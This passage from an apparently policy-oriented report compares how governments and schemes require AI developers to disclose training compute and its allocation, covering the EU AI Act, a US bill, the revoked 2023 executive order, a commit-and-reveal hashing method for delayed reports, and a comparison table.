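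The European Union comes closest to requiring prompt information about compute, but only for individual models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. The Commission then publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. Developers must also record each model's training compute, training time and energy use and give these records on request to the EU's AI Office, which must protect any trade secrets in them. The public therefore learns that a model is on the list but not how much compute it used, and developers do not have to report how they divide their compute.

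Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put it on the market. The report includes how they have used the model in developing other models, but a developer may have used the model internally for months before the report is due. Signatories also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish.

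The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill from July 2026, would also rely on confidential reporting. According to IFP, developers would send the Department of Commerce periodic private reports on the risks of internal use and would have 72 hours to report critical incidents. A regulator that wanted to know a developer's compute holdings or safety share would still have to ask for them separately.

### The US reporting order of 2023

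The US government once set out to collect figures on compute holdings. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that trained very large models or owned large computing clusters. Owners would have to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. The initial reporting threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s running at eight-bit precision.

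In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly notifications of current activities and plans for the next six months. A company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, and the public would not have seen the answers. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but its design shows that a government can ask companies about their compute holdings without asking about their research methods. The order did not schedule a public release, so researchers would have benefited from the figures only if the government later chose to publish them.

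### Commit and reveal

A long lag gives a developer time to rewrite its report before anyone sees it. The developer might change its definition of safety work after learning what a competitor had reported, or report figures from a more flattering week. "Commit and reveal", a standard technique in cryptography, prevents this without making the report public early.

The technique relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file. A developer could use it as follows:

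1. At the end of the quarter, the developer completes its report in a fixed format.
2. It generates a long random string and attaches it to the report.
3. It calculates the hash of the two together and publishes only the hash, in a public register that records the date.
4. A year later, it releases the report and the random string.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, the report is the one the developer wrote a year before.

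The random string prevents guessing. If the report gave only a safety share to one decimal place, there would be 1,001 possible values from 0.0% to 100.0%, and a rival could instantly hash each one and see which matched. With a random 256-bit string attached, the rival would have to try more than 10^77 strings for each value.

A developer could make a separate commitment for each figure, each with its own random string. It could then reveal its safety share after a month, its compute allocation after a quarter and its contract prices after two years. The register should accept only one commitment for each figure and period, so that the developer cannot submit several versions and choose one later. If the developer found an honest mistake, it would publish the original figure with the correction beside it.

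A matching hash proves only that the developer has not changed its report, not that the report was true. A developer that entered 10% when the real share was 6% would still pass the test. To check the figure's accuracy, someone must compare the report with the developer's records, preferably before those records are lost.

The developer could also refuse to reveal the report when the date arrived. The public would know that it had broken its promise but still could not read the figures. Giving an auditor a sealed copy and the random string on the first day would solve this problem. If the auditor also tested the report against the compute logs at that time, the public would eventually get a figure that the auditor had checked and that was protected against rewriting.

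Commit and reveal does nothing for people who need information during the lag, since they can see only a 64-character hash. It makes the figure more trustworthy once it is revealed, so it is best suited to figures that stay useful for years, such as spending covered by a promise or the past totals researchers use to test their estimates.

### The schemes side by side

The table compares the main schemes with two versions of delayed disclosure. The "who can act in time" column assumes that readers want to respond within about a month when a developer changes how it uses its compute.

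| Scheme | When the public sees the figures | Who sees them first | What it protects | What it hides from the public | Who can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily compute spending | About a day later | Public and rivals together | Research methods | AI-driven research reported as inference | Rivals, and regulators that have the power |
| Fortnightly allocation reports (Dean and Larsen) | At the end of each two weeks | Public and rivals together | Total compute, if only shares appear | Brief swings and misclassified work | Regulators, rivals and parties to a slowdown |
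| Total research transparency (*AI 2040*) | Almost immediately | Everyone together | Model weights and customers' data | Little else | Anyone with the expertise, and both governments |
| Filtered transparency (*AI 2040*) | When auditors release redacted reports | US and Chinese auditors | Some research methods | Redacted evidence | The two governments |
| Notice before training (Belfield) | Before the run, for details that are safe to publish | Home governments, for the rest | Security details and some commercial plans | Whatever only governments receive | Evaluators and government agencies |
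| Tiered reports (Charnock and colleagues) | Every 90 days, or after a significant change | Regulators and auditors, for sensitive details | Detailed compute allocation | Weekly changes and uncovered months | Regulators and auditors, if told of changes promptly |
| Embedded evaluators | When they publish, with redactions | Evaluators | Anything the developer may redact | Possibly most of the evidence | The developer, after a warning |
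| Internal-use summaries (California and New York) | No scheduled date | A state office | The whole summary | The whole summary | The state, within its limited powers |
| Quarterly reports, 45-day lag | 45 days after the quarter | Public and rivals together | Recent changes and some unfinished purchases | Short surges and current allocation | Almost nobody |
| Quarterly reports, one-year lag, with commit and reveal | A year after the quarter | An auditor, if one holds a copy | Most current plans | Everything from the past year | Only the auditor |
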